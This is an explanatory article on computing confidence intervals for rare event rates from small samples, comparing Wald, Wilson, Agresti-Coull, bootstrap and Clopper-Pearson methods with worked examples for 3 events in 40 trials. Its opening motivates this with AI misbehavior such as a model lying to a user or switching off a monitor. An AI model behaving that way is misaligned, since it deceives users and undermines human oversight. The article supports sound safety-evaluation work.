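# Confidence intervals for rare AI misbehavior rates measured in few trials

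## What a count such as 3 in 40 says about the true rate

AI safety testers often measure how frequently a model misbehaves, such as by lying to a user or switching off a monitor, by running one test many times and scoring each run yes or no. Serious misbehavior tends to be rare and runs cost money, so testers often find only a handful of cases, or none, in a few dozen runs. An analyst can use this count to calculate a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the unknown true rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in a stated share of the repeats, usually 95%.

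Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 40 runs. Each run is a trial and each misbehavior an event, so there are n = 40 trials and x = 3 events. The observed share, 3/40 or 7.5%, describes only those 40 runs. The true rate, p, is the probability that a trial of this kind produces an event, and nobody can observe it directly. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an event in one trial and none in the next, and a second batch of 40 trials on the same model could easily give 1 event or 6.

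Three events in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate of 2% and with one of 15%. The difference matters once people use the model, because in a million situations like the tested one, a 2% rate would mean about 20,000 events and a 15% rate about 150,000.

### The binomial model

To get from a count to a range for p, an analyst needs a model of how counts arise. The usual one is the binomial model, which rests on three assumptions:

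- The tester fixes n in advance, and does not stop when enough events have turned up.
- The probability of an event is the same p in every trial.
- The trials are independent, so that someone who already knows p learns nothing about one trial from the outcome of another.

Real AI tests can strain all three, for instance when forty runs share a few scenarios, but the calculations below suppose that they hold. The probability of exactly k events is then, in the form given by *Duality between confidence sets and hypothesis tests*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley:

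$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Any particular sequence with k = 3 events in n = 40 trials, such as events in trials 5, 17 and 31 only, has probability $p^3(1-p)^{37}$, because the probabilities of independent trials multiply. There are 9,880 such sequences. If p is 7.5%, each has a probability of about 0.0000236, and together they come to 23.3%. So even a model whose true rate is exactly 7.5% would produce exactly 3 events in only about 23.3% of such tests.

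The table applies the formula to four true rates. Each row gives the share of 40-trial tests that would end with each count.

| True rate | 0 events | 1 event | 2 events | 3 or more events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 14.5% | 4.6% |
| 7.5% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 22.7% | 58.6% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 95.1% |

A model with a true misbehavior rate of 2% will show no misbehavior in 45% of 40-trial tests, but it will misbehave three or more times in nearly 5% of them. The probability of exactly 3 events in 40 trials is 0.7% at a true rate of 1%, 3.7% at 2%, 23.3% at 7.5% and 8.2% at 15%. The count therefore fits the observed rate of 7.5% best, but a true rate of 15% would still produce it about a third as often, so it is only weak evidence against 15%. It is much stronger evidence against a true rate of 1%, which would rarely produce 3 events.

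Each of these percentages is the probability of a count given an assumed true rate. The 23.3% is the probability of seeing 3 events if the true rate is 7.5%, not the probability that the true rate is 7.5%, so the four percentages need not add up to 100%. Much of the confusion about confidence intervals comes from reading such percentages as probabilities of the true rate.

### Coverage and the nominal level

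Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, gave the theory of confidence intervals its standard form. He saw that Bayes' theorem could in principle give probabilities for the true rate p from the data, but only to someone who already had a probability distribution for p before the data came in. In his view p is generally an unknown constant, so such a distribution is meaningless, and where it does have meaning the statistician usually doesn't know it. He therefore asked for a rule by which the statistician calculates a lower and an upper limit from the result of an experiment and states that the true value lies between them. The rule is acceptable if that statement is correct in, say, 95% of experiments, whatever the true value is. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, had already applied the idea to counts like 3 in 40.

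Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which a method's interval contains the true rate, p. In 40 trials the count can be anything from 0 to 40, and the method assigns an interval to each of these 41 counts. The coverage at a given p is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain p (Agresti and Coull, 1998, *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*).

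Suppose the true rate is 2%, and a method's intervals contain 2% when the count is 0, 1 or 2 but lie entirely above it when the count is 3 or more. The table gives a 4.6% chance of 3 or more events, so the method's coverage at 2% is 95.4%. If the interval for 3 events also contained 2%, coverage would be 99.2%. If the interval for 2 events excluded it, coverage would be 81.0%. No cut-off gives exactly 95%, because moving it by one event adds or removes the whole probability of that count.

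The nominal level is the coverage that a method's designer aims for, here 95%. Neyman's definition required the coverage to equal this level exactly for every possible true value. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) points out that this is impossible for binomial counts unless the analyst adds artificial randomness to the procedure. Some designers therefore require coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, while others, including Brown, Cai and DasGupta, accept coverage that stays close to 95% and sometimes dips below it. Agresti and Coull observe that statistical theory defines a method's confidence level by its worst-case coverage, while most practitioners probably have average coverage in mind. The difference matters when testing for rare misbehavior because the true rates of interest are near zero, and an average over all rates can hide poor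 coverage there.

Coverage alone is not enough to judge a method, because the interval from 0% to 100% has perfect coverage and is useless. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for small AI evaluations, lists coverage and width as the classic measures of an interval.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

A 95% interval misses the true rate in up to 5% of experiments, and the analyst can choose how to divide that 5% between misses that are too high and misses that are too low. A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit, and typically allows 2.5% for falling entirely above the true rate and 2.5% for falling entirely below it. A one-sided bound allows the full 5% in one direction. A one-sided upper bound fails only if the true rate is higher than the bound, and it sets no lower limit. It suits a tester who only needs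 to know how high the rate could be.

The textbook chapter *Theory of Tests, p-Values, and Confidence Intervals* builds a two-sided 95% interval by combining a 97.5% lower bound and a 97.5% upper bound. The interval's upper limit is therefore higher than a one-sided 95% upper bound from the same data and the same kind of test, so anyone comparing two published upper limits has to know whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

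### Building an interval by test inversion

The definition of coverage provides a standard for judging rules for constructing intervals, but not a method for finding one. The usual method is test inversion, which collects all the rates that a statistical test would not reject given the data. For 3 events in 40 trials and a two-sided 95% interval, it works as follows.

1. Choose a candidate for the true rate, say 1%.
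2. Suppose that the candidate is correct, and calculate the probability of a count at least as far out as the one observed. At 1% the expected number of events is 0.4, so 3 is on the high side, and the probability of 3 or more is 0.7%.
3. Reject the candidate if that probability is 2.5% or less, and otherwise keep it. The 1% candidate goes.
4. Repeat for every rate between 0% and 100%. The rates that survive make up the interval.

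If the true rate is 2%, the probability of 3 or more events is 4.6%, so the interval includes 2%. At 15%, the expected number of events is 6, so the relevant probability is that of 3 or fewer. That probability is 13.0%, so the interval also includes 15%. At 25% it is 0.5%, so the interval excludes 25%. With this test, the lower limit is between 1% and 2%, and the upper limit is between 15% and 25%.

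The two-sided interval contains a true rate of 2%, but a one-sided lower bound would exclude it. At that rate, the probability of 3 or more failures in 40 trials is 4.6%. This is above the 2.5% cutoff for each side of the two-sided interval and below the 5% cutoff for an analyst who wants only a lower bound.

The recipe works because the true rate is one of the candidates, and the test wrongly rejects it in at most 5% of experiments, 2.5% on each side. The interval therefore contains the true rate in at least 95% of experiments. Neyman proved that each set of confidence intervals corresponds to a set of "regions of acceptance", the results that would not count against a given candidate, and that suitable regions of acceptance always yield confidence intervals.

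A different test gives a different interval. Agresti and Coull derive the Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals by inverting tests, and the three differ because each test measures differently how surprising a count is. In rare cases, the values a test keeps have a gap between them. The textbook chapter gives an example comparing 7 events in 262 with 30 in 494, where a common test keeps an odds ratio of 0.99, rejects 1.00 and keeps 1.01. The chapter's remedy is to include the gap in the interval. The test in the four steps above cannot leave a gap, because as the candidate rate rises, the probability of 3 or more events only rises and the probability of 3 or fewer only falls.

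### What the 95% refers to

Once a tester has calculated a 95% interval from the 3 events, the true rate does not have a 95% probability of lying inside it. Neyman considered this question and wrote that the answer is "obviously" no. The 95% is the probability, before the data are collected, that the rule will produce limits that contain the true rate. Afterwards the limits and the true rate are all fixed numbers, so the rate either lies between the limits or does not. Neyman compared such a fixed quantity to the thousandth decimal of π, which was unknown to him but which no experiment could make random.

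Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the belief that, for example, a particular 95% confidence interval must have a 95% probability of containing the true value. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule that takes two observations of a continuous quantity and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The rule captures the true mean in 50% of experiments, so it is a 50% confidence procedure. But nobody who has seen the interval would give it a 50% probability of containing the mean, since it is either empty or contains every number.

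Even people with training often think a 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge six statements about an interval, one of which made this mistake about a true mean. Respondents endorsed about 3.5 statements on average, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small AI evaluations (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), warns against the same confusion. A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but calculating one requires a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the data.

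A tester can claim only that the method's intervals contain the true rate a stated share of the time over many uses. Neyman stressed that those uses need not involve similar problems. If a laboratory calculated a thousand independent intervals for different models and different kinds of misbehavior, each with coverage of exactly 95%, it could expect about 950 to contain their true rates, but it could not tell which ones did.

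Researchers disagree about whether that record justifies any belief about one interval. Morey and colleagues think it does not, and they quote Neyman, who wrote in 1941 that the user of an interval merely decides to behave as if the true value were inside. The statistician Shalizi argues in his online notebook *Confidence Sets, Confidence Intervals* (2022) that if a method's intervals close in on the true value as the data grow, then an interval from that method is evidence that the true value lies in it. The standard intervals for a rate do close in this way, and they use the whole count, whereas the silly rule depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Shalizi's position is therefore reasonable here, although what happens as the data grow gives only limited reassurance at n = 40.

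Shalizi also interprets a single interval without assigning a probability to the true rate. Either the interval contains the true rate, or the tester happened to draw an unrepresentative set of trials, or the model behind the calculation is wrong. The 5% error rate covers only the second possibility. If the 40 runs used near-copies of one prompt, the binomial model would be wrong, and the interval could miss the true rate far more than 5% of the time.

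## The Wald interval, its failure near zero, and the Wilson correction

The simplest test to invert treats the observed share as if it followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The Wald and Wilson intervals both start from this approximation and differ in one substitution. The difference hardly matters in large tests of common outcomes. With 3 events in 40 trials, though, the two upper limits differ by four percentage points, and with 0 events, only the Wilson interval has any width.

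### Deriving the Wald interval

Score each trial 1 if it produces an event and 0 if it does not. The observed share, written p̂, is the average of the n scores. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

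In 40 trials, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points if the true rate is 2%, and 5.6 points if it is 15%.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a nearly normal distribution, and a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. With z standing for 1.96, the following inequality therefore holds in about 95% of experiments, provided that n is large enough:

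$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The tester knows p̂, n and z and wants to find p, which appears on both sides. The Wald interval avoids the algebra by putting p̂ in place of p under the square root:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 3 events in 40 trials, p̂ is 0.075 and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.0694. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives an estimated standard error of 0.0416, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.0816. The Wald interval therefore runs from −0.7% to 15.7%.

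Agresti and Coull, in a comment published with the 2001 paper by Brown and colleagues, trace the use of the Wald interval to Laplace's work of 1812. Brown and colleagues found that it was used almost universally. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* lists several recent works that use or recommend it for evaluating language models.

### Limits below zero and intervals with no width

A rate cannot be negative, so the lower limit of −0.7% is wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that the lower limit falls below zero whenever the observed share is less than 1/(1 + n/z²). For 40 trials that threshold is 8.8%, which means 3 events or fewer. It follows that in any test with at least 14 trials, the lower limit is negative only when the count is 1, 2 or 3, which are the counts that testers of rare misbehavior tend to get.

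Analysts often cut the interval off at zero and report 0% to 15.7%. This removes the negative rates, but the interval still includes a true rate of 0%, which is impossible because the model misbehaved three times. It also includes 0.1%, a rate at which 3 or more events would occur in about one test in 100,000.

The upper limit is also too low. If the true rate were 18%, a run of 40 trials would produce 3 or fewer events 5.4% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level would reject 18% only if that probability were below 2.5%, but the Wald interval excludes 18% anyway.

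The second visible fault appears when x is 0. The observed share and the estimated standard error are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would prove that the model never misbehaves, whether it came from forty clean trials or one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows both faults on a 20-question benchmark of how well language models use software tools, where some Wald intervals extend beyond the range from 0 to 1 and others collapse to a single point.

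### Adding up the coverage at a true rate of 2%

An analyst can see when a Wald interval has a negative lower limit or zero width. Poor coverage doesn't show in a single interval, but a short calculation can reveal it. Suppose a model's true misbehavior rate is 2% and a tester runs 40 trials. The table lists the Wald interval for each count of misbehaviors, whether it contains 2%, and how often that count would occur.

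| Events in 40 trials | Wald interval | Contains 2%? | Probability at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | no | 44.6% |
| 1 | −2.3% to 7.3% | yes | 36.4% |
| 2 | −1.8% to 11.8% | yes | 14.5% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 15.7% | yes | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.7% to 19.3% | yes | 0.7% |
| 5 or more | lower limit of 2.3% or higher | no | 0.1% |

The intervals for counts from 1 to 4 contain the true rate, and these counts have a combined probability of 55.3%. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in nearly half of such tests. Almost all of the misses come from tests with no events, where the interval lies wholly below the true rate. In a safety test, underestimating the rate this way is worse than overestimating it.

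Coverage gets worse as the behavior gets rarer. With 40 trials, it is 33.1% at a true rate of 1% and 18.2% at 0.5%. Brown and colleagues point out that for any fixed number of trials, coverage falls to zero as the true rate does, since nearly every test then ends with no events. At a somewhat higher true rate of 7.5%, coverage is still only 80.4%. The intervals for 0 and 1 events both miss the true rate, as the interval for 1 event stops at 7.3%, and these two counts make up 18.8% of tests.

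The Wald formula can also mislead a tester who is planning an experiment. A common way to choose the number of trials is to fix the margin of error and solve the formula for n. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, did this with a margin of four percentage points. For an expected rate of 1%, the formula gives only 24 trials. If the true rate is 1%, 79% of such tests will produce no events, and the Wald interval will contain the true rate in only 21.4% of all such tests. At an expected rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 3 trials, and the coverage is 0.3%.

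### Erratic coverage and the textbook rules

Most users of the Wald interval know that it works poorly for small samples, but it also improves less steadily than they expect as n grows. Brown and colleagues calculated its exact coverage for many combinations of n and p. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at n = 591, then drops to 0.792 at n = 592.

The cause is the interval for a single event. Its upper limit is 0.5006% at n = 591, just above the true rate of 0.5%, and 0.4997% at n = 592, just below it. A test with 592 trials has a 15.3% chance of producing exactly one event, and the interval from such a test no longer contains the true rate. Coverage then climbs to 0.948 at n = 953 and falls to 0.852 at n = 954, where the upper limit for two events drops below 0.5%.

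Similar jumps occur when n stays fixed and the true rate changes. With 100 trials, coverage is 0.952 at a true rate of 10.6% and 0.911 at 10.7%. With 40 trials, coverage is only 0.919 even at a true rate of 50%, where the normal approximation should be at its best. Raising the nominal level does not fix the problem. Brown and colleagues found that for every n up to 45, the nominal 99% Wald interval has coverage below 99% at every true rate.

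Brown and colleagues collected the conditions that 11 popular textbooks set for using the Wald interval. The best known is that both np and n(1 − p) should be at least 5, or in stricter versions at least 10. Other textbooks apply the same test to the observed share, require that the range within three standard errors of the share not include 0 or 1, or require only a large n.

Testers can't check the rules' conditions on np, because p is unknown. They can check conditions on the observed share, but Brown and colleagues consider these meaningless as guarantees of coverage. Coverage is a property of a method over all the counts that could have occurred, so it also depends on what the tester does when a rule forbids the interval, and the rules don't specify that.

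The Wald interval's coverage can also fall well below the nominal level when the rules are satisfied. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 87.5% with 1,279 trials (6.4 expected events) and 89.8% with 1,876 trials (9.4 expected events). At a true rate of 12.5%, 40 trials give exactly 5 expected events and a coverage of 88.3%. According to Brown and colleagues, for large n the coverage can be as low as 87.0% among true rates with at least 5 expected events, and as low as 90.5% among those with at least 10.

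Even if the rules worked, they would be of little use for rare misbehavior. A tester who suspects a rate of 0.5% would need 1,000 trials to expect 5 events, and a tester who sees 3 events in 40 trials would learn from the rules only that the Wald interval is unsuitable.

### Why the bootstrap fails too

Analysts who distrust a formula often use the bootstrap, which finds the interval by simulation. The ordinary version draws 40 outcomes at random, with replacement, from the 40 observed, so some trials can appear more than once and others not at all. It records the share of events in this resample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the recorded shares as the interval.

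If the test produced no events, no resample can contain one, so every recorded share is 0 and the interval is again 0% to 0%. Drawing more resamples doesn't change this, because they all come from the same 40 clean trials.

With a few events, the bootstrap does produce an interval, but it repeats the Wald interval's central mistake. The blog post *Bootstrapping a Proportion* shows that resampling yes-or-no outcomes is equivalent to drawing counts from a binomial distribution whose rate is the observed share. For 3 events in 40 trials, the simulation therefore shows how counts would vary if p were exactly 7.5%, but not which other rates could have produced 3 events. Removing 2.5% of the resampled counts at each end leaves a range of 0 to 7, so the interval runs from 0% to 17.5%. Like the trimmed Wald interval, it includes 0%, which is impossible because events occurred.

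Bootstrap intervals have no better coverage than Wald intervals. At a true rate of 2%, the bootstrap interval contains the true rate only when the count is 1, 2 or 3, which happens in 54.6% of tests. The Wald interval contains it in 55.3%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared the methods in a simulation of small evaluations. The researchers drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. Both the Wald and the bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 trials, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Few of the true rates were close to zero, so the simulation understates how badly both methods do on rare misbehavior.

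### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wald interval calculates its standard error from the observed share. When that share is 0, the standard error is also 0, as if the result would never vary between repeated sets of trials. When building an interval by test inversion, it is better to test each candidate rate with the standard error calculated from that rate.

If a test finds no events in 40 trials, the true rate could still plausibly be 2%. At that rate the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the observed 0% is only 0.9 standard errors below 2%, and the Wilson interval includes 2%. The Wald method instead estimates the standard error from the observed 0%, which gives 0, so it rejects 2% with apparent certainty.

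Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, a note of four pages, introduced the interval that follows from this choice. It keeps p under the square root and solves the original inequality. Squaring both sides gives

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic inequality:

$$\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p^2 - \left(2\hat p+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p + \hat p^2 \le 0$$

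The left side, plotted against p, is a parabola that opens upward, so it is negative or zero between its two roots. The roots are the limits of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 3 events in 40 trials, z²/n is 0.0960 and the inequality becomes 1.0960p² − 0.2460p + 0.005625 ≤ 0. Its roots are 0.0258 and 0.1986, so the Wilson interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%.

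Each Wilson limit lies 1.96 standard errors from the observed share, with the standard error calculated at that limit. At a true rate of 2.6%, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the observed 7.5% is 4.9 points higher. At 19.9%, the standard error is 6.3 points, and 7.5% is 12.4 points lower. The interval extends much further upward than downward because higher rates produce more variable counts, and a model with a fairly high rate can by chance misbehave only a few times in a test. The Wald interval uses a standard error of 4.2 points in both directions, which is too large below the observed share and too small above it.

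The Wilson interval fixes both visible faults. Setting p = 0 in the quadratic leaves p̂², which is positive whenever the test produced at least one event, so the interval then excludes 0% and all negative values. With no events, the interval still has a positive width, and its upper limit for 40 trials is 8.8%.

The Wald interval also has zero width when every trial fails. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, use Wilson intervals to report how often language models break the formatting of the documents they write. In many combinations of model and test condition, all 180 outputs failed, which gives a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100% for the true failure rate, where the Wald formula would have given 100% to 100%.

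The Wilson interval's coverage is also closer to the nominal level than the Wald interval's. At a true rate of 2%, only the Wilson intervals for 0, 1 and 2 events in 40 trials contain the true rate, so coverage is 95.4%, the same figure as in the earlier example. In the simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to the nominal level even for the smallest tests. Both intervals use the normal approximation, so most of the Wald interval's problems come from its estimated standard error.

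### The pull toward one half and the Agresti-Coull interval

The Wilson interval for 3 in 40 has its centre at 11.2%, well above the observed share of 7.5%. The formula for the centre explains the shift:

$$\tilde p = \frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}$$

The centre of the Wilson interval is the share of events after adding z², or about 3.84, imaginary trials to the real ones and counting half of them as events. Agresti and Coull describe it as a weighted average of the observed share and one half. With 40 trials, the observed share has a weight of 91.2% and one half has a weight of 8.8%. The weight on one half shrinks as the number of real trials grows. For 30 events in 400 trials, the observed share is 7.5% and the centre is 7.9%.

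The centre is pulled toward one half because the standard error is largest at a rate of 50%, which makes candidate rates on the side nearer 50% harder to reject. The pull does not assume that the model misbehaves half the time. The centre is not a better single estimate than the observed share, so a tester can report the share of 7.5% with the interval from 2.6% to 19.9%, even though the share is not in the middle.

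Agresti and Coull used the centre to build a simpler interval, originally for teaching. It takes the Wald formula and replaces the observed share with p̃ and the number of trials with ñ = n + z²:

$$\tilde p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{\tilde n}}$$

For 3 events in 40 trials, ñ is 43.84 and p̃ is 0.1122, so the interval runs from 1.9% to 20.6%. Rounding z² to 4 gives a version that is easy to remember, in which the tester adds two events and two non-events and then applies the Wald formula. Here that means 5 events in 44 trials, which gives an interval of 2.0% to 20.7%.

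The Agresti-Coull interval always contains the Wilson interval. The Wilson formula averages the variances at the observed rate and at one half, while the Agresti-Coull formula uses the variance at the averaged rate, which is never smaller than the averaged variance. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared the expected lengths of five intervals, including the Wald and the Wilson, and found that the Agresti-Coull interval was the longest throughout.

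The extra width of the Agresti-Coull interval gives it somewhat higher coverage for rare events. With 40 trials, its coverage stays above 95% at every true rate up to 3%. However, its lower limit can still be negative, as it is for 0 or 1 events in 40 trials. Agresti and Coull preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and reserved their own for elementary courses.

### Where the Wilson interval falls short

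The Wilson interval still assumes that the observed share varies symmetrically around the true rate, like a normal variable. This assumption fails for rare events, because the count cannot go below zero but has a long tail on the high side.

With 40 trials and a true rate just under 0.44%, the expected number of events is 0.18, and a single event lies 1.96 standard errors above it. Under a normal distribution, a result that high would occur 2.5% of the time, but 16.3% of such tests produce at least one event. The Wilson interval starts at 0.44% for one event and higher for more, so only the tests with no events give an interval that contains the true rate, and the coverage is 83.7%.

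More trials do not fix this. Brown and colleagues show that for large n, coverage at a true rate of 0.1765/n approaches 0.838. As n grows, the dip moves to lower true rates, about 0.04% with 400 trials, but stays about as deep. Smaller dips occur just below the lower limits for 2 and 3 events. All of these errors put the interval too high, so the tester overstates the rate. This is the more cautious mistake for a safety test, but it matters when someone uses the lower limit to argue that a model misbehaves at least that often.

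The Wilson interval for 3 events in 40 trials has the same weakness. Its lower limit is 2.6%, and a model with that true rate would produce 3 or more events in 8.4% of tests, far more than the intended 2.5%. This is why the interval excludes a true rate of 2%, which test inversion with exact binomial probabilities includes. The upper limit of 19.9% is much closer to its target, since a model with that true rate would produce 3 or fewer events in 3.0% of tests.

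Brown and colleagues repair the weak spot by replacing the lower limits for the smallest counts. When n is large and p is small, the number of events nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of events, λ = np. For a count of x events, they look for the λ at which a test would produce x or more events exactly 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2!}+\dots+\frac{\lambda^{x-1}}{(x-1)!}\right) = 0.95$$

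The new lower limit is λ/n. For one event the equation reduces to e^(−λ) = 0.95, so λ = 0.051. For two events λ is 0.355, and for three it is 0.818. The repair can put the whole 5% error allowance on one side because the interval for 0 events already contains all rates this close to zero, so a low count cannot cause a miss.

Brown and colleagues recommend changing the limits only for 1 and 2 events in tests of fewer than 50 trials, and only for 1, 2 and 3 events in tests of 51 to roughly 100 trials. The table shows the effect for 40 trials. Its last two columns give the coverage before and after the change, at a true rate just below the ordinary Wilson limit in the same row.

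| Events in 40 trials | Wilson lower limit | Modified lower limit | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44% | 0.13% | 83.7% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 1.38% | 0.89% | 89.4% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 2.58% | 2.58% | 91.6% | 91.6% |

The modified Wilson interval for 3 events in 40 trials is therefore the same as the ordinary one, and coverage still dips to 91.6% when the true rate is just below its lower limit. Brown and colleagues accepted that their choice of which limits to change was partly ad hoc, but defended it, arguing that the Poisson distribution is clearly the more accurate approximation for the small counts affected.

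The statistician George Casella raised a more basic objection in a comment on their paper. He was uncomfortable with any interval whose coverage can fall below its stated level, and wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". He proposed a continuity correction, which accounts for counts being whole numbers by shifting the count half an event outward on each side. For 3 in 40, the Wilson formula then uses 2.5 events for the lower limit and 3.5 for the upper, and the interval widens to 2.0%–21.5%.

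Brown and colleagues rejected the proposal. In their calculations for 25 trials, the corrected interval had coverage far above 95% and was noticeably longer. They added that the correction does not in principle guarantee 95% coverage at every true rate, and that testers who insist on that guarantee would get shorter intervals from methods that use the binomial probabilities directly.

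## The Clopper-Pearson interval and guaranteed coverage

A tester who needs a 95% interval to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time has to use exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation, as Clopper and Pearson did in 1934. Their interval comes from the four-step test inversion described earlier, using a test that allows up to 2.5% error on each side. In that example, with 3 events in 40 trials, the lower limit was between 1% and 2% and the upper limit between 15% and 25%.

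### Solving for the two limits

The lower limit L is the rate at which 3 or more events have a probability of exactly 2.5%. The upper limit U is the rate at which 3 or fewer events have that probability:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{40}\binom{40}{k}L^k(1-L)^{40-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{40}{k}U^k(1-U)^{40-k}=0.025$$

Neither equation has a simple algebraic solution, so in 1934 Clopper and Pearson published charts for reading off the limits. Solving the equations by computer gives an interval from L = 1.57% to U = 20.39%.

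A reader can check the upper limit by adding four terms. If the true rate is 20.39%, each trial has a 79.61% probability of no event.

| Events | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7961⁴⁰ | 0.00011 |
| 1 | 40 × 0.2039 × 0.7961³⁹ | 0.00112 |
| 2 | 780 × 0.2039² × 0.7961³⁸ | 0.00559 |
| 3 | 9,880 × 0.2039³ × 0.7961³⁷ | 0.01815 |
| 3 or fewer | sum | 0.02497 |

The sum is 2.5%, apart from rounding. For the lower limit, it is easier to add up the probabilities of fewer than 3 events. At a true rate of 1.57%, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 events are 53.1%, 33.9% and 10.5%, which leaves 2.5% for 3 or more.

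The Wilson interval for the same data, 2.6% to 19.9%, differs mainly at the lower end.

Software usually gets the limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters that set the shape. To see the connection, imagine that each of the 40 trials draws a random number between 0 and 1, and that an event occurs if the number is p or less. Each trial then has probability p of an event, as it should. The test produces 3 or more events exactly when the third-smallest of the 40 numbers is p or less, and the third-smallest of 40 such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 38. The probability of 3 or more events at rate p is therefore the share of that distribution lying below p, and L is its 2.5% quantile, the point with 2.5% of the distribution below it. By the same reasoning with the fourth-smallest number, U is the 97.5% quantile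 of the beta distribution with parameters 4 and 37. For x events in n trials the general form is

$$L = B(0.025;\; x,\; n-x+1) \qquad U = B(0.975;\; x+1,\; n-x)$$

where B(q; a, b) is the q quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. In Python, the calculation takes a few lines:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

x, n, alpha = 3, 40, 0.05
lower = beta.ppf(alpha / 2, x, n - x + 1) if x > 0 else 0.0
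upper = beta.ppf(1 - alpha / 2, x + 1, n - x) if x < n else 1.0
print(lower, upper)   # about 0.0157 and 0.2039
```

The two conditions are needed because both parameters of a beta distribution must be positive. With no events, the lower limit is 0, and with events in every trial, the upper limit is 1. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the 95% quantile of the second distribution, which is 18.3% for 3 events in 40 trials.

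### Why coverage never falls below 95%

The Clopper-Pearson interval inverts a test, so it misses the true rate only if the test wrongly rejects that rate. This happens in at most 2.5% of experiments on each side, for any p and n.

The argument uses no approximation, but it only gives an upper limit on how often the interval misses the true rate. The actual frequency is usually well below that limit. The table shows this frequency for 40 trials at six true rates.

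| True rate | Interval entirely above it | Interval entirely below it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0% | 99.2% |
| 7.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 99.1% |
| 15% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 96.2% |

Coverage exceeds 95% partly because event counts are whole numbers, so the probability of a miss on each side usually cannot reach the 2.5% that the method allows. At a true rate of 2%, the interval misses only when 4 or more events occur, which has a probability of 0.8%. Coverage also jumps as the true rate changes. It rises from 97.5% to 99.6% as the true rate passes 1.57%, because the interval for 3 events then starts to contain the true rate.

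The other reason applies only near 0 and 1, so it matters for rare misbehavior. If the true rate is below the upper limit for a test with no events, no interval can lie entirely below the true rate. With 40 trials that limit is 8.8%, so at lower true rates the 2.5% error allowance for such misses goes unused. Agresti and Min (2001) point out in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that coverage in this region is therefore above 97.5%, not just 95%. With five trials or fewer, every possible rate falls in this region or its mirror image near 100%.

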